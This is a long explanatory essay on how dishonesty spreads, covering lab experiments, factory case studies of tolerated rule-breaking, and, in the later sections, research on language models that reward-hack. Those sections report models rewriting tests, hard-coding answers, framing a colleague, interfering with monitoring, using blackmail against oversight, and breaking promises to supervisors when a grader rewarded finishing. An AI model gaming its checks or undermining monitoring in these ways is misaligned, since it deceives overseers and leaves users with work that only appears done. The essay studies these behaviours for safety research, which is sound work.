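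Reeck and Ariely also ran three experiments using a dots task in which an answer for one side paid ten times as much as an answer for the other. In the first, 19 of 36 people ended up always choosing the better-paid side, and in the second, 15 of 78 did. They answered faster once they started doing this, perhaps because they had stopped weighing each decision, but pressing the same button repeatedly takes less thought anyway. Some cheated from the first trial, which fits a dishonest character or a quick calculation better than gradually getting used to cheating.

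In the third experiment, 45 per cent of people who saw a running total of their earnings became continuous cheats, compared with 10 per cent of those who saw how often they had chosen each side. This is some evidence against the self-perception explanation, because a tally of biased answers should have made it easier for people to conclude that they were cheats and carry on cheating. The tally may instead have reminded them of their standards or made them think the experimenter was keeping count.

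### Stopping and making amends

Habituation also predicts that people will remain dishonest after the temptation shrinks. Belot and van de Ven (2019), in *Is Dishonesty Persistent?*, tested this with a game in which sellers privately drew a red or green card and tried to convince buyers that it was green. With high stakes, a seller earned €30 for succeeding and nothing for failing. With low stakes, the amounts were €18 and €12. Halfway through, the stakes changed. Belot and van de Ven describe the share of sellers with red cards who lie in the second half as

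$$y_2 = a + (1-\lambda)\,b\,h_2 + \lambda\,b\,h_1 + \phi$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ equal 1 if the stakes were high in the first and second halves and 0 if they were low, $a$ is the rate of lying under low stakes, and $b$ is how much high stakes increase that rate. The general trend over time is $\phi$, and $\lambda$ measures how much earlier temptation still affects lying. If two groups face low stakes in the second half but only one faced high stakes in the first, their rates of lying in the second half should differ by $\lambda b$.

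In the first experiment, lying fell from 87 to 27 per cent when high stakes became low. Sellers who started with low stakes lied 48 per cent of the time, so those who had faced high stakes may have been making up for their earlier lies. A second experiment added a group whose stakes stayed low throughout. Lying fell in that group too, to 49 per cent, compared with 37 per cent among sellers who had previously faced high stakes. The 12-point difference is consistent with making amends but could be chance (p = 0.18). Nothing suggests that several rounds of lying made people more dishonest, though with about 30 sellers in each group, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

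Other evidence on repeated lying also weighs against a general slippery slope. Belot and van de Ven cite a review of 90 studies in which people privately observed a random outcome and reported it for money. Participants who did this repeatedly showed no clear tendency to become more or less truthful. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* describes an experiment in which dishonesty declined slightly over time. The researchers suggest that pay may explain the contrast with Garrett's result, because their participants earned money from every correct trial, while Garrett's earned it from one trial chosen at random.

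According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Crimes and misdemeanors*, some people seem to compensate for a lapse with good deeds, while others go on to worse offences. An average across both groups could easily show no change.

Stable differences between people explain part of what looks like escalation. *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior* reports a game in which 85 per cent of participants deceived another player in the first round. Everyone who had been honest stayed honest in the second round, and 68 per cent of the deceivers sent the same message again. The researchers count an equally deceptive second message as escalation, but people whose honesty never changed would produce the same pattern. Stable differences do not explain everything, however, because most of the sellers who lied for €30 stopped when the stakes fell,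 and Belot and Schröder found no reliable correlation between different kinds of misconduct in the coin-sorting job.

Self-perception theory can explain the sellers who stopped lying, since someone who lied for €30 can blame the money and keep a good opinion of himself. It less easily explains the sellers whose stakes were low throughout, who had a weaker excuse for lying yet lied less as the game went on.

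## Workplaces that tolerate some rule-breaking

Managers often know about a breach of the rules and let it pass, whereas in most experiments on dishonesty nobody has approved the cheating. A claims manager, for example, may know that his clerks skip the required second reading of simple files, and say nothing because the files are nearly always right. Under self-perception theory, this should do little harm, since a clerk who can attribute the skipped reading to her manager's tolerance learns little about her own character from it. Under moral disengagement theory, it should be harmful, because she might use the same excuse to justify cheating on her expenses.

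### The gypsum plant

The sociologist Alvin Gouldner studied a gypsum mine and wallboard factory in upstate New York between 1948 and 1951, and published two books about it in 1954. *Alvin W. Gouldner and Industrial Sociology at Columbia University* (Chriss, 2001) describes how managers rarely enforced the rules on lunch breaks or clocking in, and might ignore it when a worker "borrowed" a tool. Workers could also take home cheap wallboard and were often absent at harvest time, according to the University of Bergamo's *Wildcat strikes at the Gypsum Plant*. Gouldner called this leniency the indulgency pattern.

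Workers also smoked beneath the no-smoking signs. They told the researchers that the rule was a "dead letter", there only because the fire insurers wanted it. Managers warned them when an inspector was coming, and the workers stopped smoking until he left. Yet the safety rules had broad support, though they were more numerous and complicated and required an official report whenever anyone needed first aid. Ignoring the smoking rule had evidently not led workers to ignore every rule. But the safety rules protected the workers, so their support is weak evidence about how they treated the company's property.

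In 1948 the plant manager died, and his successor, whom Gouldner called Vincent Peele, began to enforce the rules. Burawoy (1982) reports in *The Written and the Repressed in Gouldner's Industrial Sociology* that Peele introduced new rules and formal discipline, tightened supervision and made it harder to move between jobs. He also ended "government jobs", factory slang for things people made or mended for themselves at work, and stopped injured workers from recuperating in the sample room. Workers became less willing to cooperate and eventually walked out in a wildcat strike, which their union had not authorised.

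In the Bergamo summary, the strike follows immediately from the crackdown. According to Burawoy, it came later, under Peele's successor, after several other provocations. An urgent order had arrived from another plant that was on strike, a company engineer had antagonised the chief union steward, and workers were worried about new machines and angry about broken promises.

Burawoy also doubts that Peele's arrival caused the crackdown. The plant had changed managers six times in 24 years, and only the last change threatened the leniency. Any manager might have become stricter, because the company had begun installing $1.5 million of new machinery before the old manager died, competition had increased, and higher unemployment had weakened the workers' bargaining position.

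The case still suggests that people come to see tolerated rule-breaking as part of their pay. Managers had won cooperation and loyalty by being lenient, so enforcing the rules broke an unwritten agreement. An insurer that suddenly disciplines clerks for skipping the second reading might lose more goodwill than if it had enforced the rule from the start.

### Homers in an aircraft-engine factory

Michel Anteby found a narrower kind of tolerance at a French aircraft engine factory, the subject of his 2008 book *Moral Gray Zones*. Its workers used company tools and materials during working hours to make "homers", objects for their own use. Korn Ferry's *Eyes On You* reports that blacksmiths, welders, fitters and electricians had made ashtrays and scale models there for decades. The plant's manager offered to help Anteby with his research but asked him not to tell anyone they had met.

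Anteby argues in *Identity Incentives as an Engaging Form of Control* that this leniency gave managers influence over the workers. The leniency applied only to some workers, and it strengthened their sense of belonging to a skilled trade. For example, a welder who spends his shifts on routine parts can show his colleagues his skill by making a fine model. If he values that opportunity, he has a reason to keep his supervisor's goodwill.

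Anteby's definition of a gray zone, quoted in Fastcase's *Moral Gray Zones*, requires "at minimum, a supervisor's tacit or explicit approval". Lagace and Anteby, in *What's Good About Quiet Rule Breaking*, present such a pact as useful to both sides when workers do not abuse the privilege. Some workers evidently did abuse it, because Anteby's book has a chapter on homers "gone wrong". The factory is a favourable case because its managers had tolerated homers for decades, whereas managers elsewhere may have ended a similar practice as soon as it became a problem.

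Supervisors may tolerate rule-breaking that harms their team. In *A (Bounded) Preference for Rule Breakers*, Wakeman, Yang and Moore (2025) examined six seasons of professional ice hockey in North America. Coaches picked rule breakers more often than players who kept to the rules, even though the fouls may have made the team less likely to win. The preference held for minor offences but not major ones, and it reversed for players whose rule-breaking was extreme.

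### Behind the curtain

Rule-breaking can also help the employer. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a mobile phone factory in southern China, then the second largest in the world. It was designed so that managers could see across floors the length of several football fields, and a whiteboard beside each line showed its hourly output.

Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the lines for a month as ordinary recruits, and only three senior managers knew who they were. Their new colleagues taught them quick ways of doing their tasks, and how to switch to the official methods when a manager or customer approached. The hidden practices included:

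- **Barcodes:** The official method was to put barcoded covers on circuit boards one at a time and later take every board out of its rack again for scanning. Operators scanned the stickers while they were still on the roll, so they handled each board only once.
- **Gloves:** Many operators wore one glove or cut off the fingertips, which made fiddly work faster. They put on full pairs when a customer visited.
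- **Staffing:** The rules allowed one operator per station, but one student counted 17 people at 13 stations. Before an important visit, a colleague led the extra workers away to a rest area.
- **Records:** On one line, the operator filling in the whiteboard always wrote that the line had made exactly 240 units in the hour, whatever the computer showed.

Operators earned a flat wage per shift, so the shortcuts brought them no extra money. They said they needed the shortcuts to meet their targets, and that explaining a better method to managers was more trouble than hiding it. Output fell when managers were watching. Junior supervisors helped hide the shortcuts, and one line leader said the best leaders keep "one eye closed and one eye open".

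Bernstein returned ten months later and ran an experiment on 16 lines, each with a day crew and a night crew. He had planned to make the work more visible, but an operator said her line would be more productive with curtains all around it. He chose two lines at random and screened them from view for five months.

| Average defect-free units per hour | Before the curtains | With the curtains | Change |
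|---|---|---|---|
| Two curtained lines | 216.0 | 240.0 | +24.0 |
| Fourteen other lines | 219.1 | 218.2 | −0.9 |

The gain of 24.9 units relative to the other lines is about 11.5 per cent. Bernstein's estimates range from 14.5 to 24.9 units, depending on how he adjusted for differences between lines and days. His most cautious method, which compares each crew's average before and after the curtains were installed, gives a gain of 21.2 units, with a 95 per cent interval from about 2 to 40. Even this interval may be too narrow, because the method treats the two crews on a line as independent although they shared the same machines.

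The novelty of taking part in an experiment does not obviously explain the rise in output. Output rose more at night than by day, even though the night crews believed the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing. But the crews swapped shifts roughly every month, so each also worked days behind the curtain.

Operators gave about equal credit to three changes. They could fix temporary problems without anyone objecting, they could try out ideas before having to defend them, and they lost less time to interruptions and hiding. The students on the lines recorded 16 innovations in the first week. On one line, operators copied down English error messages they couldn't read, and a supervisor had the messages translated and posted the translations beside the computer.

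A line leader said that operators would still refer serious or persistent problems to engineers or managers, and the factory's computers kept recording output and defects. But operators also moved the whiteboard outside the curtain and kept filling it with false, smoothed figures, while screens inside showed the real ones.

The curtains did not give anyone permission to break rules. Managers could still walk in, and some operators felt more at risk of being caught because they could no longer see managers coming. Bernstein did not measure theft or lateness, so the experiment cannot show whether small breaches led to others. It suggests that an employer may do better by metering results without watching how people achieve them. For example, the insurer could count closed files and check them for mistakes, but let the clerks decide how to work through them.

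### How corruption becomes normal

In 2003, Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand proposed a model of how leaders' tolerance can have much worse results. They define corruption as the misuse of authority to benefit a person, part of the organisation or all of it. Aizawa (2019), in *Why Corruptions Become Normalized*, summarises the model's three processes. Through institutionalisation, corruption that began with the leadership becomes part of the organisation's routine. Through rationalisation, people find excuses for it. Through socialisation, newcomers learn to accept both the practice and the excuses, as *Business as usual* describes.

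At the insurance company, this might begin when a director lets clerks reject doubtful claims unread to meet one quarter's target. The next target requires the same pace, so a clerk who reads every claim falls behind. Her colleagues tell each other that most claimants were exaggerating anyway, and they teach new recruits the shortcut in their first week. This can happen without anyone setting out to cheat customers. "In most instances, the behavior creeps up on people," Anand says in the University of Arkansas's *Business As Usual*.

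The excuses work well enough that corrupt people "tend not to view themselves as corrupt", according to a passage from the 2003 paper reproduced on organism.earth. Ashforth and Anand add that the three processes reinforce one another and resist change, so the remedy has to address the whole system. Replacing the director would not be enough if the clerks still needed the shortcut to meet their targets.

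Misconduct can take hold this way even when everyone in a firm knows about it. Jenkins and Delbridge studied a company whose commercial success had always depended on lying. Employees accepted lying as a normal part of the job, and it became more entrenched over time.

All three processes also occurred in the phone factory. Using extra operators had become routine because the line could not meet its targets without them. Workers justified their shortcuts by saying that managers did not know how the job was really done, and they taught recruits when to hide. The model therefore explains how a breach becomes permanent better than it predicts whether the breach will grow or do harm. It also cannot show how often tolerance leads to corruption, because people rarely investigate breaches that stay small.

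### Consent, limits and concealment

| Setting | What people did | Who accepted it | Who might lose by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gypsum plant | Came late, borrowed tools, smoked | Managers | The company and its fire insurers |
| Engine factory | Made objects for themselves | Supervisors, for some workers | The company |
| Phone factory | Used unofficial methods, smoothed records | Junior supervisors | The company, and customers if quality suffered |
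| Normalised corruption | Misused their authority | Leaders | Often outsiders, such as customers |

The clearest difference is whether the people who stood to lose had agreed to it. A manager with the authority to give away wallboard can make it a gift rather than a theft, so the worker who takes it home needs no excuse. The same manager cannot consent for the fire insurers, so warning smokers about an inspection was a small deception of an outsider. Likewise, the claims director may excuse clerks from a second reading meant to benefit the company, but not from treating customers honestly.

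Shared, specific limits probably help as well. The gypsum workers knew which rules nobody enforced, and the phone operators distinguished a temporary problem from a fault that needed an engineer. A clerk who may skip the second reading on claims below $500 knows where her permission ends. If her manager tells her only that the numbers have to look good this month, she can use the same reason to justify the next breach.

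Managers in all three factories relied at least partly on ignoring rule-breaking, so none of the cases shows what open permission would do. Ignoring it creates its own problems. A new manager can quickly abolish an unspoken privilege, as Peele did, and recruits who learn a harmless shortcut also learn to deceive the people above them. In the phone factory, workers used the same habits of concealment to hide both better methods and false records.

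Open permission might avoid these problems but encourage more people to commit the permitted breach, as the Haifa day-care fine may have done by seeming to permit lateness. Suppose that 20 of 100 clerks skip the second reading against the rules, and a quarter of those 20 go on to inflate their expenses, making 5 dishonest claims. If the manager allows the shortcut, 80 clerks might take it. There would be 4 dishonest claims if 5 per cent of those 80 inflated their expenses, but 8 if 10 per cent did. Permission could therefore increase misconduct overall even if it made each clerk who takes the shortcut less likely to go on to other misconduct.

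### Assigning permission at random

Research on misconduct has concentrated on monitoring, financial incentives and moral reminders, according to Burbano and Chiles. To learn whether permission keeps a breach small, an experimenter would have to vary the permission itself. She could adapt the Berlin library job with the box of pens. The rules would require workers to fill in every field of a book's record, including a tedious one such as the page count, and she would divide them at random into five groups:

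| Group | Treatment of the page count |
|---|---|
| Enforced | The software rejects a record without it |
| Forbidden | Workers can skip it but have been told not to |
| Blind eye | As above, but a supervisor sees the gaps and says nothing |
| Specific permission | The supervisor says they may skip this field and no other |
| Vague permission | The supervisor says not to worry too much about the rules |

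She would then count missing pens, exaggerated hours and careless entries in the other fields. If tolerating one breach encourages others, the group whose skipping was ignored should behave worse than the group forbidden to skip. If clear limits contain this effect, specific permission should lead to less misconduct than vague permission. She would have to compare whole groups, including people who never skipped the field.

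Workers might also steal less because they are grateful for an easier job. A sixth group, still bound by the rule but given an unexpected extra break, would help separate the effect of gratitude from that of permission.

The experiment would need almost 700 people in each group, compared with about 30 in the coin-sorting job, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in theft from 10 to 15 per cent of workers. AI developers can make a similar comparison more cheaply by adding a sentence of permission to a model's training instructions.

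## Language models that learn to cheat their training tests

A language model can earn a high score without doing the work, just as the claims clerk can by closing files unread. Developers first pretrain a model by training it to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Later they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. On coding tasks, the grader usually runs the model's program against a set of tests and rewards the model when the program passes.

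Suppose the task is to write a program that adds up any list of numbers, and the tests check that 2 and 3 give 5 and that 10 and 4 give 14. One attempt adds the numbers. Another returns 5 for the first list and 14 for the second, so it would fail on any other list. Both pass, so training reinforces both. The second is a reward hack, because it earns a high training score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

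Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, note that developers' own reports show recent frontier models still cheating their training tests. Developers can use a monitor to catch cheating and deduct points for it, but the team warns that this may teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

### How hacking starts and carries over

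To count hacks exactly, researchers need a task where they can easily check whether a model that passed the test actually solved the problem. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds one from a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given 3, 5 and 7, for example, the player can reach 22 with 3 × 5 + 7. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can edit both. It can solve the problem, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test so that anything passes. Training rewards it whenever the test passes. The researchers separately check its answer against the original problem and count a hack when the test passes but the answer is wrong.

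Only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to hack during reinforcement learning, while the others got better at the game. Khalifa and his co-authors then took the models that had not hacked and, before reinforcement learning, trained them to imitate 15,599 worked examples from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. They had kept every example that passed the test, as is common practice, so about 1.2 per cent of the examples, or fewer than 200, were hacks that o4-mini had sometimes used when it could not find a solution.

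Those few examples changed what some of the models learned next. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from China, hacked 96 per cent of the problems. When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples beforehand, the same model hardly hacked and solved about 78 per cent of the problems honestly. But Llama 3.1-8B, which is about the same size, almost never hacked even after seeing the contaminated examples.

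The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems unrelated to the number game. Khalifa and colleagues showed each model up to three of the tests for a problem and hid the rest. Another model then judged which solutions that passed the visible tests involved cheating, such as copying in the expected answers. The share of these solutions judged to involve cheating rose from 3 to 38 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4 to 41 per cent for its coding version. Qwen2.5-7B had cheated in the number game by rewriting the test, so it had apparently learned something more general than that one trick.

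Part of this rise may come from a loss of skill. The percentages count only solutions that passed the visible tests, so they go up if honest solutions become rarer, even if cheating does not become more common. For example, three cheats make up 3 per cent of 93 passing solutions but 38 per cent of 8. Honest solutions would have to fall that sharply, from 90 to 5, to explain the whole increase. Some of the models stopped producing honest solutions in the number game as they learned to hack, so the same could have happened here to some extent. Penalising hacks in the number game also reduced Qwen2.5-7B's cheating on HumanEval, from 38 to as little as 15 per cent.

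### From cheating to wider misconduct

A model that copies in test answers on a new set of problems is still cheating in the same way. Emergent misalignment is a broader change, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to behave badly in many other ways. Researchers first described it in models they had trained to write insecure code.

Mia Taylor and colleagues asked in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) whether harmless cheating could have the same effect. They wrote more than a thousand example answers that exploited the scoring method on small tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. They trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and two versions of Qwen3 to imitate these answers. The models cheated in new settings too, and preferred less knowledgeable graders when they could choose. GPT-4.1 also behaved badly in ways unrelated to scoring, such as fantasising about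 ruling as a dictator and encouraging users to poison their husbands.

This shows that the spread is possible, but the training was unusual. As Khalifa's team points out, the researchers deliberately used hacks for most of the examples, whereas ordinary training data contain only a few. The models also copied cheats that somebody had written for them, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a model finds that cheating is rewarded.

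According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned reward hacking in its production training became misaligned on unrelated tests. Outsiders had no access to those models and did not know the details of the training, so Golechha, Black and Bloom, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, rebuilt the experiment with four models that anyone can download. Two were Olmo 3 models, with about 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and two were OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with about 20 and 120 billion.

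#### The institute's experiment

The researchers trained the models on programming-contest problems, after removing the easy ones. The test system contained three deliberate flaws that let a program pass without solving the problem. Passing the tests counted four times as much as setting out the reasoning in the required format.

The models learned about the flaws in one of two ways. In the prompted version, the researchers described the hacks in the instructions and told the model not to use them. In the other version, they left the hacks out of the instructions and instead trained the models beforehand on about 70,000 invented blog posts, news stories and research papers describing the hacks, a method called synthetic document finetuning.

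Golechha and colleagues also trained baseline models on the same problems with the flaws disabled. Reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't learn to cheat, so only a difference from the baseline counts as an effect of cheating.

In the prompted version, all four models learned to hack under most settings, despite the instruction not to. In the document version, both Olmo models learned to hack in both of their runs, while neither GPT-OSS model did.

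The researchers then gave the models six tests of misconduct, which mixed questions about their views with situations where they could do harm. One tested whether the model would frame a colleague, and another whether it would interfere with a monitoring system. A separate model judged an answer misaligned only if it showed clear malice, deception or a pursuit of power. The prompted runs below are among those with the worst misconduct in their transcripts, and the document runs are all those that learned to hack. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

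| Run | Framed a colleague | Interfered with monitoring | Average of six tests | Average without the colleague test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, Olmo 7B | 18% | 1% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Prompted, GPT-OSS 20B | 4% | 18% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Prompted, Olmo 32B | 27% | 7% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
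| Documents, Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 6.3% | 2.5% |
| Documents, Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 5.7% | 3.8% |

The model's average misbehaviour rate of 12.8 per cent came mostly from one situation, in which it framed the colleague about two times in three. It did little wrong elsewhere, so this looks more like a specific weakness than a general change in behaviour. The size of the weakness was unstable, since a second run of the same model under the same conditions produced a rate of 39 per cent.

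The comparison with the baselines weakens the result further. In the document version, Olmo 32B became significantly more misaligned than its baseline. Olmo 7B had higher scores, but the evidence for it is less clear because its baseline had also drifted towards misalignment. In the prompted version, most models did worse than their baselines on the colleague and monitoring tests, but GPT-OSS 120B hardly changed. The baselines were also not always an exact match, because the researchers had trained them with a penalty for moving far from the original model, while several of the hacking runs had a smaller penalty or none.

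Because of a configuration mistake, models in a third version received both the documents and the prompt. One Olmo 7B run in this version averaged 14.8 per cent, the highest average in the study, and scored 71 per cent on the colleague test. GPT-OSS 120B also learned to hack in this version but became significantly less misaligned.

Golechha's team concludes that hacking leads to wider misalignment only inconsistently. The models they used may be hard to corrupt by any method. When they trained Olmo 32B on insecure code, the standard way of producing emergent misalignment, its average misalignment rose by only about 4 percentage points.

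The researchers also suspect that the way a model hacks affects how much carries over to other situations. In some runs, the model's written reasoning worked through the problem honestly, but its final answer cheated. This happened more often when the penalty for moving away from the original model was high. A model that has memorised a trick without reasoning about it might have less to carry over. The researchers present this as a hypothesis based on a few runs.

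### Why cheating might spread

One explanation is that training changes the character a model plays. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by all kinds of writers, including liars and criminals. If developers then reward it for cheating, the easiest adjustment may be to make it sound more like people who cheat, who also do other bad things in the pretraining text. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence of this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many patterns. One pattern, associated with morally dubious characters, became more active in models that had turned misaligned. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced the misbehaviour.

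The Wang experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the pattern and the behaviour changed with it. It doesn't show how often reward hacking activates such a pattern. A model could learn that exploiting one flaw in one test is rewarded without sounding any more like a villain, and that may be what happened in the GPT-OSS 120B run that hardly changed.

Training on the institute's documents about cheating raised the average misconduct score of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before either model had earned any reward for hacking. Reading about cheating may have been enough to bring out other misconduct that the models associated with it. But the other two models' scores did not change at this stage, and one of those models, Olmo 7B, ended up with the highest scores after it had learned to hack. Heavy training on any subject might also weaken a model's earlier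 safety training, which GPT-OSS had received from OpenAI. Researchers could test for this by training the same models on as many invented documents about an innocent subject, such as beekeeping.

If learning one bad behavior makes a model more likely to show others, the same should be true of good behavior. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations from areas such as health and education, and the models also improved in situations they hadn't been trained on.

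#### Traits that ride along

A trait can also spread because it happens to accompany whatever the grader rewards. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that the biologist George Price published in 1970 to explain how selection changes a population:

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here $T$ is the average level of a trait across the model's answers, $s$ is how strongly a particular answer shows it, and $\omega$ is the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. The first term is positive when the answers that become more likely are the ones that show the trait. The second term measures any change in how strongly the same answer shows the trait. It is zero for any trait a reader can judge from the answer alone, since a flattering reply is equally flattering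 whichever version of the model wrote it.

Suppose that 20 of a model's 100 typical answers cheat and 80 are honest attempts. Ten of the cheating answers and eight of the honest attempts mislead the user about what the program does. A training step makes each cheating answer 1.5 times as likely, which makes each honest attempt 0.875 times as likely. The share of misleading answers rises from 18 per cent to 10 × 1.5 + 8 × 0.875 = 22 per cent, even though the grader never scored answers on whether they misled the user. If a tenth of the answers in each group had been misleading, the share would have stayed at 10 per cent.

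The equation also implies that selection cannot spread a trait that appears in none of the answers. This may be why fewer than 200 examples mattered so much in the number game. Training cannot reinforce rewriting the test if the model never tries it, and the examples made sure that the model sometimes tried.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small Qwen model that answered arithmetic questions with a user's hint attached. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. Their estimates closely followed the measured change in how much incorrect hints swayed the model. This supports their estimation method but is hardly a test of the equation, which holds by definition. They propose hitchhiking as a mechanism for emergent misalignment but do not test it. If a model learns to cheat at coding and then frames a colleague in an unrelated test, the equation shows only that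 answers framing the colleague became more likely, not why rewards for code affected them.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy mathematical model. A trick that exploits a flaw in one test works only where that flaw exists, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards can help on any task. If a model trains on 1,000 tasks of one kind, a trick for that kind can earn rewards on all of them. If the tasks are split evenly among 100 kinds, the same trick helps with only ten, while the habit may help with all 1,000.

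### Siding with the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3, meaning the extent to which the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims to satisfy the grader acts like one that aims to help users whenever the grader rewards what users want.

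The researchers therefore made the grader's preferences conflict with those of OpenAI's leaders. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost, while the leaders wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Stating the preferences in the instructions would have been simpler, but a capable model might have disbelieved them or realised it was being tested.

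Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, even though it could complete its task only by using that tool. The researchers did this with an early and a late version of o3, both saved during reinforcement learning and without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, told that the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
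|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed little. When it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its word, so its honesty seems to have depended on the grader's rewards.

Højmark and colleagues also tested whether the late version had become more suggestible and would follow any authority it had read about. They used trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the late version followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders or European law more than the early version did. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the two versions differed much less, so general suggestibility is an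 unlikely explanation.

They also found a direct link with hacking. They measured how far the grader's supposed taste in code shifted what a model wrote. The shift was 33 percentage points for the ordinary GPT-OSS 120B and 86 for a copy that other researchers had trained to hack. Training another model, Kimi K2.5, to hack raised its shift from 2 points to 15.

A model that has taken on the character of a villain should misbehave even when it thinks that honesty earns the reward, while a reward-seeker should then behave well. The late version of o3 fits the description of a reward-seeker. One of the institute's hacking models may also be one, because telling it in its instructions that it was under evaluation reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to behave well did. That comparison involved only two models and small differences. If it holds up, ordinary tests of misconduct will miss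 part of the problem, because a reward-seeker that recognises a test has a reason to pass it.

The rise in reward-seeking may not occur in all models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the procedure on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. This result could fit van der Weij's framework if Olmo's training was less varied than o3's, but the two models differ in many other ways. A fairer test would train copies of one model for the same length of time, some on a single kind of task and others on many, and compare how closely each copy followed its grader.

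## Telling a model in training that cheating is acceptable

Developers rarely find every flaw in their training tests before a model does, so some try to change what the model learns from exploiting one. Their main method, inoculation prompting, is to add an instruction during training that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues described the method in 2025 in *Inoculation Prompting*. Nevan Wichers and colleagues also described it that year, in work that Anthropic summarises on its research blog.

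Suppose a developer has thousands of coding tasks with sample solutions, and knows that some of the solutions just copy in the expected test answers. She adds "hard-code the solution to pass the tests" to every task, trains the model to imitate the solutions, and removes the sentence before release. Wichers and colleagues tested this method in four settings where models learned from flawed examples. The models picked up less of the bad behaviour and kept most of the skills that the examples taught. In reinforcement learning, the model instead makes its own attempts with the instruction in its prompt.

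The method can be selective. Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction, the model wrote in English but still in capitals. The instruction had already accounted for the Spanish, so training only had to teach the model to use capitals.

A simple calculation shows why this might work for cheating. Suppose a model chooses between an honest solution and a cheating one, which it picks with probability $p$. When it trains on an example of cheating, the pressure on it to cheat more is proportional to $1-p$. If it would cheat 5 per cent of the time without the instruction, $1-p$ is 0.95. If the instruction raises that rate to 80 per cent, $1-p$ falls to 0.20. Most of the cheating then comes from the instruction, so training does less to turn the model into the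 kind of character that cheats. The wider misconduct that sometimes follows reward hacking should also be rarer.

Researchers disagree about whether the instruction works by giving permission. In the original theory, a model that cheats on request is following instructions, much as a clerk is when she skips a check with her manager's consent, so rewarding it does not teach disobedience. A member of Wichers's project came to doubt this. Commenting on the team's forum post *Inoculation prompting*, the member said they thought the instruction makes the model behave even worse than its training examples, so training does not strengthen a cheating persona. The calculation above is compatible with either theory because it doesn't depend on why the instruction makes cheating likely. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that Tan and colleagues also reduced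 misalignment with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which describes a bad character without giving permission for anything.

Dubiński and colleagues also report Anthropic's finding that inoculation reduced misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 per cent in the company's reinforcement learning. Anthropic has begun to use inoculation in training its Claude models.

### Permission given in advance

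An inoculation prompt must be present whenever the model might learn to cheat. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether a developer could give the model the same message beforehand and have it last through later training.

The experiment used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a correct program would usually fail. The model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by returning the expected answers, and the prompt described both tricks. Models that learned to use them ended up cheating on almost every attempt.

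Some models also had one of two versions of an inoculation prompt. The first said the only goal was to pass the grading script. The second asked the model to cheat whenever it could, to help the developers find weaknesses, and added that "reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case".

Jose and Stastny then gave each model a misalignment score, the average of ten measures. Eight came from 101 scenarios in which another model tried to get it to deceive, help with crimes or misbehave in other ways. The ninth was how often the model used blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system, and the tenth was how often it framed a human trader for breaking the rules. Five runs that learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36, higher than models that never learned to cheat. Models trained with an inoculation prompt cheated just as much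 but scored about the same as those that never learned to cheat.

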